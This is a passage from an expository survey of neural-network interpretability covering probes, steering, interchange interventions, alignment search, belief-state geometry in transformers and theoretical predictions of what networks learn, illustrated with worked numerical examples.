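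Unlike a probe, steering provides evidence that later parts of the network respond to the direction. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) relates this difference to two philosophical accounts of what makes an internal state represent something. On one account, a state represents cats if it carries information about cats, which is roughly what a probe tests. On the other, it represents cats if the system uses it to produce behaviour directed at cats, which is closer to what an intervention such as steering tests. Philosophers increasingly combine the two accounts.

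But a direction can steer a network without being the one the network normally uses. Suppose a later component computes $w \cdot h$ from the activations $h$. Adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ changes the result by $\alpha (w \cdot v)$, so even if $v$ overlaps only slightly with $w$, a large enough $\alpha$ will have a big effect. A large $\alpha$ can also push the activations far outside their normal range, and we may learn little about how the network usually works from its behaviour there.

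The label may be wrong as well. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. A vector labelled "sycophancy" because it makes a model flatter people might instead represent agreeing with them, or writing in the style of a cheerful salesman.

Chalmers also discusses an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also gave related advice, such as flying to Rome to see the tower. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", it didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". The edit affected more than one completion, but it didn't give the model anything as general as a belief about where the tower is. Even a clean steering result leaves out most of an explanation, because it doesn't show how the network computes the concept or how later layers use it.

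### Testing a whole algorithm

An algorithm makes more detailed predictions than a single concept because it specifies how its variables combine. Geiger and colleagues write down an algorithm that might explain the network, search for activations that could correspond to the algorithm's variables, and check by experiment whether those activations play the same causal role.

The experiment is an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines formally. The researcher runs the network on a base input but sets some of its activations to the values they take on a different input, the source. Sharkey and colleagues did this when they pasted activations for Italy into a prompt about France. Here the researcher also makes the same swap in the algorithm, which gives an exact prediction of what the network should do.

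Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, $a + b + c$. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = a + b$ at some location $L$ and then adds $c$. With $(1, 2, 3)$ as the base input and $(4, 5, 6)$ as the source input, replacing the base value of $S$ with the source value in the algorithm gives $(4 + 5) + 3 = 12$. If the hypothesis is right, copying the activations at $L$ from the source run into the base run should change the network's answer from 6 to 12.

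One successful swap doesn't show that the hypothesis is right. Suppose $L$ really holds $b + c$, and the network adds $a$ afterwards. The same swap then gives $(5 + 6) + 1$, which is also 12. With $(4, 5, 7)$ as the source, the hypothesis still predicts 12, but this network would output $(5 + 7) + 1 = 13$.

Researchers therefore try many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If each input is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are a million combinations of base and source. A network that computes $a + b$ at $L$ would match the algorithm on all of them, for an IIA of 1. A network that computes $b + c$ there would match only when $c - a$ is the same in the base and the source, which happens in 67,000 cases, for an IIA of 0.067. Both networks always add correctly, so comparing their ordinary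 outputs wouldn't distinguish them.

### Searching for the variables

Real networks rarely store a variable like $S$ in its own neurons. Suppose two neurons hold $n_1 = 3S - 4c$ and $n_2 = 4S + 3c$, and the network outputs $(7n_2 - n_1)/25$, which equals $S + c$. For the base $(1, 2, 3)$ the neurons hold −3 and 21, and for the source $(4, 5, 6)$ they hold 3 and 54. Copying only $n_1$ from the source gives an output of 5.76, and copying only $n_2$ gives 15.24. Neither is 12, the output expected when only $S$ is replaced, so anyone who tested single neurons would reject a correct hypothesis.

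We can solve this by swapping along a direction. The combination $3n_1 + 4n_2$ always equals $25S$, whatever $c$ is. If we change the activations along that direction until $S$ is 9, and leave the perpendicular direction unchanged so that $c$ stays at 3, the neurons become 15 and 45. The output is then $(315 - 15)/25 = 12$, as predicted.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds such directions automatically. It first rotates the activations, which amounts to choosing a new set of perpendicular directions. It then swaps the values along some of those directions, compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to reduce the error.

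Because the search picks the mapping that best fits the hypothesis, researchers have to test the result on inputs that the search didn't use. They also have to keep the mapping simple, since an unrestricted one can make any algorithm fit. Even a perfect score may not show how the network represents a variable. In one of the paper's two experiments, the search found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal", but the researchers could break this variable down into parts that recorded only which words were present. In the other experiment, a variable for whether two things were equal didn't break down in this way.

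The hypothesis can come from an existing theory. Geiger and colleagues took theirs from natural logic, a system for working out whether one sentence follows from another by comparing matching phrases. They trained two language networks on pairs of sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". The one based on the transformer BERT got 88% of new pairs right, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed the structure of the logic. The other, an older design (an LSTM), got only 46% right and showed no such structure.

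### How a language model checks a price

Researchers had trained all of these networks for the task in question. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) instead applied the method to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with seven billion weights. They gave it the price of an item and asked it to say yes only if the price fell within a certain range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars. Alpaca got 85% of these questions right.

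Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms that would each always give the right answer. They then searched for each algorithm's variables at several layers and positions in the prompt. A random rotation, with no search, gives an estimate of the score to expect by chance.

| Algorithm | Variables tested | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
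| Both boundaries | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits, as a single item | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Suppose the base question is whether 5 dollars is between 3 and 8, and the source question is whether 2 dollars is between 4 and 9, so the source price is below the lower limit. If Alpaca stores whether the price is above the lower limit in the directions that the search found, then replacing their values in the base question with those from the source should change its answer from yes to no. Swaps like this had the predicted effect 90% of the time at the best location.

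The two boundary algorithms are compatible, since both make the same two comparisons and the left-boundary one treats the second as part of the final step. The result is good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with each limit, and evidence against the two other algorithms. The scores should be interpreted cautiously, though, because they are the best over many locations and three runs of the search, and an algorithm that seems to be wrong still scores 0.70.

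Wu and colleagues' other checks make chance an unlikely explanation. They ran the search on one pair of limits, 5.49 and 8.49, and the directions it found worked equally well for 2.51 and 5.51. The directions for both boundaries also still worked when they put irrelevant text before the question or asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". On a network with random weights, the search reached an IIA of up to 0.69, but this fell to zero in every such check. They warn that very large models may be more prone to such accidental matches.

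They also tested 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong. The IIA was still 0.71, which suggests that Alpaca was making the same comparisons and narrowly missing the answer. But none of the four algorithms makes mistakes, so none of them can explain Alpaca's mistakes.

### When the algorithm is only partly right

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) found a less clear-cut result for adding three numbers. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then tested which numbers it had already added at each layer. Up to layer 4 it kept all three separate, and by layer 11 it had only the total. Between those layers, no informative hypothesis fitted perfectly. The best was that the model had added the first two numbers, probably because a language model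 processes text from left to right and can't use the third number while processing the second.

One hypothesis, that the network holds the total somewhere, did get a perfect score at every layer. But this only means that the researchers had swapped enough activations to carry over the whole answer. It doesn't show the order in which the network adds.

Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network is in different states for different inputs. They therefore combine several algorithms, using each to explain the inputs it fits best and leaving some inputs unexplained. The higher the IIA they require, the fewer inputs the combined algorithm explains. One algorithm's overall score does not show this trade-off, because an IIA of 0.8 might mean that the algorithm is roughly right everywhere or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others.

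### Making the explanation true by construction

Finding an algorithm in a trained network is hard, so researchers can try building one in instead. Pang Wei Koh, Thao Nguyen and colleagues did this with concepts in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their networks scores a photographed bird on 112 attributes, such as wing colour, then identifies the bird from those scores alone. If the network gets an attribute wrong, a person can correct it and see how the answer changes.

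The best bottleneck network tested misidentified about 20% of birds, compared with about 17.5% for a standard network. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading arthritis from knee X-rays.

A bottleneck guarantees that the answer depends only on the scores. It doesn't explain how the network gets the scores from the pixels, and the scores may contain more than their names suggest. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that extra information can leak through the scores. If the score for "red wings" is 0.83 rather than a plain yes or no, the exact number can help identify the bird for reasons unrelated to red wings.

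*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) builds a whole algorithm into a network through interchange intervention training. The method reverses alignment search: the researcher first decides which activations should hold each variable, then adjusts the network's weights until swapping those activations has the effect it should have under the algorithm. With the three-number sum, training would adjust the weights whenever the swap from $(4, 5, 6)$ into $(1, 2, 3)$ gave anything other than 12.

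Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, start with a network that already implements a known algorithm and let training change it as little as possible. They use the scattering transform, which classifies textures. It measures how strongly an image matches wavelets, small ripples of various sizes and orientations, then does the same to the results and averages over the image. They set the network's initial weights so that it carries out exactly these steps, then train it on real images, with an optional penalty for moving away from those weights.

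The table gives the percentage of new images that each version classified correctly after training on all the available data. In the first version, only the final classifier learns. The rival design also keeps its wavelets fixed but adds layers that can learn freely.

| Images | Original algorithm | Trained, strong penalty | Trained, no penalty | Rival design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 35.42 | 40.80 | 43.25 | 21.93 |
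| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 87.10 | 91.98 | 94.45 | 91.95 |
| MINC-2500 (materials) | 40.57 | 50.03 | 57.19 | 69.61 |
| SuroTex (textures) | 94.60 | 97.63 | 98.87 | 99.47 |

The strong penalty reduced accuracy by between 1 and 7 percentage points. The drop was largest on MINC-2500, whose images are the least like pure textures, and there the rival design beat even the unpenalised version by 12 points. Knowledge of the subject helped most when data was scarce. With a tenth of the DTD training images, the unpenalised network reached 19% accuracy, compared with 11% for the same network starting from random weights.

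After training, the network's filters still looked like wavelets, especially with the penalty, while those of the randomly initialised network didn't. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because a faithful explanation requires each layer's activations to stay close to the algorithm's values, and small changes in the weights don't guarantee that. These methods also can't explain a network that has already been trained, because they work by making a different one.

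### Only what someone thought to look for

Wu and colleagues admit that "we are limited by the space of causal models we think to test". If Alpaca had used a fifth algorithm, their experiment couldn't have found it. Testing more algorithms would only partly solve this problem. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, if only because one can always add useless steps.

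The two studies of AlphaZero show that a preset list can miss concepts. With probes, McGrath and colleagues could find only the chess concepts they had defined in advance, which came from human theory and a human-made program. They also made a preliminary attempt to break down the activations without preset concepts. Schut and colleagues searched the same system without labels and found concepts that were missing from human games. A probe could not have found these, because nobody could have labelled the positions needed to train it.

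A failed test doesn't prove that the network lacks a concept or algorithm. As Wu and colleagues explain, the search may miss a variable that the network stores in a complicated, non-linear form. The researcher may also have chosen a slightly wrong concept, as happened with Othello-GPT.

The advantage of these methods is that researchers must state an explanation exactly before testing it, and the explanation can fail the test. The midpoint algorithm is a sensible way to check a price and could plausibly have been the one Alpaca used, but it did badly on the test, and readers can see how badly.

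By this standard, probes and steering explain little by themselves. Finding a concept in the activations, or showing that changing them alters the output, tells us only about a single point in the computation. Interchange interventions can support an explanation of how the network gets from one step to the next, but only to the extent that the algorithm has informative intermediate steps, the mapping is simple, and the result holds on new inputs.

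### Starting from beliefs and desires

Chalmers argues that the list should include more than concepts. People understand each other mainly through propositional attitudes, such as believing that it's hot outside or wanting it to be, and he thinks we will need something similar for AI systems. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when we know the whole proposition, it matters whether the system believes that a war has started or has the goal of starting one.

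His long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would use the facts about a network's computation to list its most important attitudes as it runs. A log for a chess program might record that the program has the goal of winning, gives an 80% probability to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and therefore adopts the goal of making that move. The philosopher David Lewis posed the same problem for people in 1974, when he asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis's case was a thought experiment, but we do have nearly all the facts about a neural network.

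Current methods fall well short. A probe needs a separate set of labels for each proposition, so it can't log a thought that nobody anticipated. Whoever labels the data must also know whether the proposition is true, which is easy for an Othello board but not for most of what people discuss with a chatbot. A probe can find something like a belief, but it isn't clear how to train one to find goals. Chalmers sees some promise in work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who used one probe for names, another for countries and a third to detect which went together. They could then combine the results into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

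Chalmers argues that even if AI systems can't believe or want anything because they have no minds, researchers can define broader versions of these attitudes that don't require a mind. He suggests that even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. Another objection is that belief and desire are crude folk categories that may fit AI systems even worse than they fit people. Chalmers accepts that researchers may need to replace them with more precise ones, but he expects to keep something close to goals and models of the world, because behaviour is hard to explain without them.

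These replies make the proposal easier to defend but less specific, since almost any system that acts on information might count as having goals and models in the broad sense. Chalmers decides in advance that the explanation will be a list of attitudes towards propositions, but leaves open what the list will contain. Producing a complete thought log would therefore require going beyond concept-first methods to discover propositions that nobody had listed beforehand.

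The log also wouldn't have to show how the network produces its behaviour. Chalmers doesn't require the network to have separate parts for beliefs and desires, and he accepts that an account of its algorithm will often predict its behaviour better. A log could correctly list a chess program's desire to win and its expectation that a queen move will achieve this, but omit every step the program took to compare that move with the alternatives. Such a log might be enough for someone who needs to know whether a system has a dangerous goal.

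## Can theory predict what a network will learn?

Researchers who explain a network by testing candidate algorithms can only test the ones they think of. Some theorists hope to replace this guesswork with calculation. The training data, architecture and training method are all known before training starts, and apart from some randomness, they determine what the network will learn. If theorists could calculate the result, they could explain a network faithfully before it was trained.

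Theorists' successes so far differ in what they predict and when. Some concern a network's activations, while others concern only its outputs and so can establish behavioural faithfulness at most. Some theorists made a prediction before checking it, while others derived something that researchers had already found. Astronomy has examples of both. Newton derived Kepler's laws decades after Kepler published them, whereas Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers then found Neptune close to that spot. Both results support the theory of gravity, but only Le Verrier's shows that we can use it to predict something astronomers have not yet found.

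### What an ideal predictor believes

The best example of a prediction about activations comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained transformers on data from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens.

Suppose someone has two biased coins. Coin 1 lands heads 80% of the time and coin 2 lands heads 20% of the time. After each flip, there is a 10% chance that the person swaps coins. We see only the results and want to predict the next one, so it helps to track how likely each coin is to be in use. The coins are the hidden states, and heads and tails are the tokens.

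Write our belief as a pair of probabilities $\eta$. Before the first flip, $\eta = (0.5, 0.5)$. When we see a token $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

Each entry of the table $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, starting in the state for that row, emits $x$ and moves to the state for that column. The denominator adds up the entries of $\eta\, T^{(x)}$, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. For heads, the table is

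$$T^{(H)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \times 0.9 & 0.8 \times 0.1 \\ 0.2 \times 0.1 & 0.2 \times 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the first flip is heads, multiplying $(0.5, 0.5)$ by this table gives $(0.37, 0.13)$. Dividing both numbers by their sum, 0.5, gives the new belief, $(0.74, 0.26)$. There is now a 74% chance that the next flip will use coin 1. A second head would raise this to 84%, and a tail would lower it to 43%.

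With two hidden states, a single number describes a belief, so all possible beliefs lie on a line. With three states they lie in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. If we mark the belief that follows each possible sequence of tokens, we get a shape that we can calculate without training a network. For a three-state process called Mess3, the shape is a fractal.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on Mess3 would contain this fractal. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token, without showing it the hidden states. For each input sequence, they recorded the activations $a$, a list of 64 numbers, to compare with the ideal belief $b$ they had calculated from the process. They used linear regression to find the $W$ and $c$ that made $Wa + c$ as close to $b$ as possible across all the inputs. When they plotted $Wa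 + c$ for each input, the points formed the fractal.

A flexible enough fit could produce an impressive picture from almost any data, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A fit that used only 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs, so that each input had the wrong one, the fit placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

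They also tested a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows that the next bit is the first of the three and an observer who knows that it is the second both give it a 50% chance of being 1, but their beliefs differ because they expect different things later. The theory implies that a good predictor has to keep such beliefs apart, even if it is trained only to predict the next token, because they affect later predictions. The transformer kept them apart. The distances between beliefs in its activations matched the distances between ideal beliefs well ($R^2 = 0.95$) and the distances between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$).

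This was a prediction because Shai, Marzen and colleagues could calculate the shapes before training anything. But the theory didn't imply that a linear map would be enough to find them. Rick Goldstein had built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The theory also didn't predict where in the network the shapes would appear, and for the three-bit process, the shape appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers.

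The regression is also a kind of probe. It shows that the activations contain the ideal beliefs, and the theory gives a good reason why they should, but the researchers didn't test how the network computes or uses them. They expect to find the same shapes in any architecture that predicts the data well, and Riechers, Elliott and Shai later found them in two older kinds of network as well as in transformers (*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, 2025). A prediction that holds for every good predictor is valuable, but theorists also have to consider the architecture if they want to distinguish between the algorithms that good predictors might use.

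### From beliefs to attention heads

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer computes these beliefs. Bayes' rule processes tokens one at a time, and each update depends on the belief before it. An attention head instead looks at all the earlier tokens at once and adds up a contribution from each. The closest it can come to Bayes' rule is to treat every token as separate evidence:

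$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big].$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state after $d$ tokens and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. The sum starts from the belief before any tokens are seen and adds the correction that each token would justify on its own.

In the coin example, a head on the latest flip raises the probability of coin 1 by 0.24. A head one flip earlier raises it by only $0.24 \times 0.8 = 0.19$, because the person has had another chance to swap. After two heads, the sum is $0.5 + 0.24 + 0.19 = 0.93$, but the correct probability is 0.84. The attention head's answer is therefore systematically wrong, and the MLP that follows has to correct it.

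For Mess3, the corrections fade by a factor of $1 - 3x$ per token, where $x$ is the chance of moving to each of the other two states. With $x = 0.15$ the factor is 0.55, and the transformer's attention to earlier tokens fell by about that factor at each step. Piotrowski and colleagues also derived the directions in which the head moves the activations, and these matched those in the transformer.

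The theory also predicts when a transformer needs two attention heads. If our coin-flipper swapped coins 90% of the time, a flip of heads would be evidence for coin 2 on the next flip, coin 1 on the one after that, and so on. The corrections would alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights can't be negative, so one attention head couldn't make both kinds. In Mess3, the corrections alternate when $x$ is above a third. As predicted, transformers with one attention head then did worse and formed an incomplete version of the shape, while those with two formed the whole shape. One head handled the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

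This is much closer to explanatory faithfulness, because it covers an intermediate step as well as the final beliefs. But the explanation came only partly in advance. Piotrowski and colleagues call the shape they found between the attention head and the MLP "previously unexpected", and the fading attention they observed encouraged them to make the assumption from which they derived the rest. They also have no equation for what the MLP does, and their formula fits less well when each token reveals a lot about the hidden state.

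### Two predictions, one network

Sometimes a theory allows more than one answer. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) ran five small random processes side by side and combined each set of five outputs into one of 432 possible tokens. The data did not label the five parts of each token for the transformer.

An ideal predictor could track every combination of the five processes' states, which takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. Or it could keep a separate belief about each process, which takes two dimensions per process, or ten in all. Since the processes were independent, both methods would give perfect predictions, so the theory of ideal prediction gives no reason to expect one over the other. The researchers added the hypothesis that training favours separate beliefs.

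In the experiment, eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, whereas a representation of every combination would have needed 135 to account for as much. Larger transformers, with room for all 242 dimensions of that representation, gave similar results. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which links the beliefs about the five processes and makes separate beliefs less accurate. The activations still fell to about ten dimensions early in training. They stayed near ten when there was little noise and slowly expanded when there was more.

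Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues made two exact, competing predictions before the experiment, and the network could have matched either or neither. They needed the experiment to choose between them. No one has yet derived the network's tendency to keep beliefs separate from how training works, so for now it is an observed regularity that theorists can use in their next prediction.

### Why the months form a circle

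All of these results depend on artificial data, but theorists have also made exact predictions for real text using a much simpler model, word2vec. Introduced in 2013, word2vec gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on which other words appear near it. It has no layers and ignores word order.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a slightly simplified version of word2vec that behaves very much like the original. Given the statistics of the text and the training settings, their equations give the embeddings at every stage of training. The statistics go into a table with one entry for each pair of words:

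$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}.$$

$P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and $P_i P_j$ is how often they would by chance. A pair that appears together twice as often as chance gets $1/1.5 \approx 0.67$, and one that appears as often as chance gets 0. The model learns the strongest patterns in this table (its leading eigenvectors) one at a time.

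This made it possible to explain a discovery about large language models. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues had found that the activations for the days of the week and the months of the year lie roughly on circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, noticed that how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. June and August, for instance, appear together about as often as October and December. They proved that the strongest patterns in such a table are always waves. The slowest wave gives month number $m$ the coordinates

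$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right),$$

which place the months around a circle, with January opposite July. Years don't repeat, so the same reasoning puts them on an open, rippling curve. Both shapes matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model.

Researchers derived the circle from the theory after it had already been observed, but the theory also led to new predictions. For example, it gives the exact looping curves that the years should trace when we plot any two of the main directions against each other, and the researchers later found these curves in word embeddings.

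The theory also explains why word embeddings of moderate size still put the months in a circle after the researchers deleted every sentence in which two months appeared together. The use of many other words, presumably including those for weather and holidays, also depends on the time of year, and the months' links to those words are enough to arrange the months in a circle.

The proof covers word embeddings, while the match with large language models has been observed but not proved. Even if the proof extended to these models, it would explain where the months are but not how the model uses them. A model that answers "What is five months after November?" might move around the circle or look up a memorised answer.

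### Why networks add with waves

Waves also appear in the modular addition networks that Nanda and colleagues examined, and again the theory came after the discovery. Morwani and colleagues offered an explanation later in 2023, in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*.

The margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong one. If the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores −0.5, the margin is 2.5. Making all the weights bigger would widen the gap, so theorists compare networks whose weights have the same overall size. They have proved that, for certain kinds of network, long training moves the weights towards values that maximise the margin on the example where it is smallest. Morwani and colleagues worked out which solution maximises the margin for modular addition in a simple network and found that it consists of waves.

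They also describe a network that solves the task without relying on a few frequencies. The task therefore doesn't force a network to use waves in this way, and a complete explanation must also include a fact about training.

The proof does not require a trained network, so in principle someone could have written it first and predicted what Nanda and colleagues would find. But the theorists already knew the result and present their work as an explanation of it. It is hard to say whether they would have chosen the right simplified network, or the right quantity to maximise, without knowing that result. Clock and Pizza networks also both use waves, so a researcher with this proof would still have had to find out how a particular transformer combines them.

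### Predicting mistakes from the training objective

Other researchers use theory to predict a network's outputs rather than its internals. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that because language models learn to predict the next word of internet text, probability would affect their performance even on tasks where it shouldn't matter. They predicted that models would do better when the task is common, when the input is probable, and when the right answer is probable text.

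One of their tests used a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". A short program can decode every message correctly, however strange. But GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was improbable.

A plausible explanation is that the model decodes imperfectly and fills the gaps with likely words. This would help when the message is an ordinary sentence and hurt when it isn't. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy found the same pattern when GPT-4 decoded step by step. Its accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was.

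Since then, developers have trained models specifically to reason, which could have removed the effect. McCoy and colleagues tested one of the first, OpenAI's o1, in 2024. It was much better at the ciphers, but its accuracy still fell from 92% on the most probable answers to 47% on the least probable. It also wrote longer chains of reasoning for improbable cases. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these figures don't measure how well current models decode ciphers. They do support the prediction that accuracy falls as answers become less probable, which held despite a large change in training.

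McCoy and colleagues made their predictions before running the tests and without looking inside any model. But they predicted only the direction of the effect, not the accuracies of 51% and 13% or which wrong answer GPT-4 would give to a particular message. Their theory therefore falls short even of behavioural faithfulness. It is also compatible with many algorithms. The model might decode each letter and then correct the result, or it might guess a whole sentence and check it against the cipher.

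### Memorising or generalising

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) predict outputs much more precisely in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Earlier researchers had found that small transformers sometimes do this by recognising a task they had seen in training and sometimes by using a general method that also works on new tasks.

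Suppose a transformer trains on sequences of coin flips, each generated by one of two coins, which land heads 80% and 20% of the time. It then sees six heads and four tails. A predictor that has memorised the two coins calculates that the 80% coin is 16 times as likely as the other to have produced this sequence, and gives the next flip a 76% chance of heads. A predictor that starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely gives $(6+1)/(10+2)$, or about 58%.

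Wurgaft and colleagues describe the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictions. Each predictor's weight depends on how well it fits the training data and how complicated it is. Memorising fits better, because the training data comes from a fixed set of tasks, and this advantage grows as training continues. But the memorising predictor is more complicated when there are more tasks, because it has to store them all. A transformer should therefore generalise first and then switch to memorising, and the switch should come later when there are more tasks.

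After fitting a few constants, they predicted the next-token outputs of transformers almost perfectly throughout training, for several kinds of task, without using the weights. Their experiments also confirmed their new prediction that the time before the switch grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks.

This is about as good as a behavioural explanation gets, but it doesn't show that the transformer computes two predictions and averages them. Some other computation could produce the same numbers, just as the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the same total as adding the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time. Wurgaft and colleagues call their approach "rational", meaning that it explains behaviour as a good solution to a problem under limits on complexity. Psychologists explain human behaviour in the same way, usually without claiming to describe what neurons do.

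Researchers could turn it into an explanation of the mechanism by looking for the two predictions and their weights in the activations, much as Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for beliefs. They could use the theory to decide what to look for, but they would still have to check whether the activations contain it.

### A physics of deep learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors argue that scattered results like these are the beginnings of a general theory. They expect it to resemble physics, with exact predictions about averages and totals and little about individual weights. Some of their best examples are:

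- **Order of learning.** Deep linear networks are networks without the fixed function between layers. If the weights start in a suitable way, theorists can calculate when such a network will learn each part of a task. It learns the strongest patterns first.
- **Sharpness.** This measures how steeply the error curves upwards as the weights change. In a simplified form of training, where every adjustment uses the whole training set, it typically rises until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), and then stays near there. With a learning rate of 0.01, it settles near 200.
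- **Training settings.** Theorists worked out how to scale a network's settings with its width. Developers can now find a good learning rate on a small, cheap model and use it on a large one.
- **Total error.** The error of large models falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power or weights.

Theorists didn't derive all of these in advance. Researchers found the curves for total error by experiment, and no theory can yet reliably predict how steep they will be from the data and the architecture. Researchers also observed the sharpness result before theorists explained it, and theorists can now explain much of it.

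We could not determine from any of these results whether a network sorts a list or counts duplicates. Simon and colleagues accept this, comparing their programme to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They say that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They point out that nobody can write a mathematical function that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, which is why people train networks to do it.

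They see two main ways theory could help interpretability. It could show when the field's working assumptions hold, such as the assumption that features are directions in the activations, and it could explain why particular mechanisms form during training. They say interpretability researchers, in turn, give theorists discoveries to explain, such as the waves in modular addition. On this view, theory often comes after the discoveries it explains, so it is a poor substitute for looking inside a network but a good way to make later investigations more productive.

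### What if nobody knows where the data comes from?

The most serious objection to explaining networks from theory is that the approach has succeeded by relying on knowledge of the data's structure. Shai, Marzen and colleagues could calculate the ideal beliefs because they had written the process that generated the data themselves, with at most five hidden states and three tokens. Nobody has written down the process that generates English, and linguists don't agree on what it would look like.

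Shai, Marzen and colleagues reply that any source of text can be represented by a hidden Markov model if the model can have infinitely many states. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone find the model or do the calculation. They also acknowledge that for language, or even a realistic board game, the full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than the network has. The network would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet predict how.

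Othello-GPT shows why a theory of compression matters. An ideal predictor of Othello moves needs information about the board position and whose turn it is. If a network had a separate dimension for every position, a linear probe could read any fact about the board, including whether a piece is "black" and whether it is "mine", meaning that it belongs to the player about to move. The real network had far too few dimensions for that, and only "mine" was easy to read. A theorist could have predicted that the network would track the board, as Li and colleagues guessed, but would have needed a theory of compression to predict whether it would represent pieces by colour or by owner.

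Much of what a network learns might be separate beliefs about separate parts of the world. Twenty independent three-state processes have about 3.5 billion combinations of states, but separate beliefs about them fit into 40 dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues think large models will be under extreme pressure to divide the world up like this. That seems likely, but we can't work out from it what the parts are.

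Researchers can test the theory on more realistic data by hiding a known process in ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction stayed the same 95% of the time and otherwise switched at random to one of its neighbours. He then trained a smaller transformer on the text alone. Because Jerpelea controlled the steering, he could calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the active direction after each token.

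A linear map from the small transformer's activations matched these beliefs moderately well, with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The map's best guess at the active direction was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer, which had access to the model that wrote the text. A comparison transformer, trained on text in which the steering jumped to any of the other seven directions, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the match therefore comes from recognising which direction is active, and only the remaining 0.08 seems to come from learning the ring.

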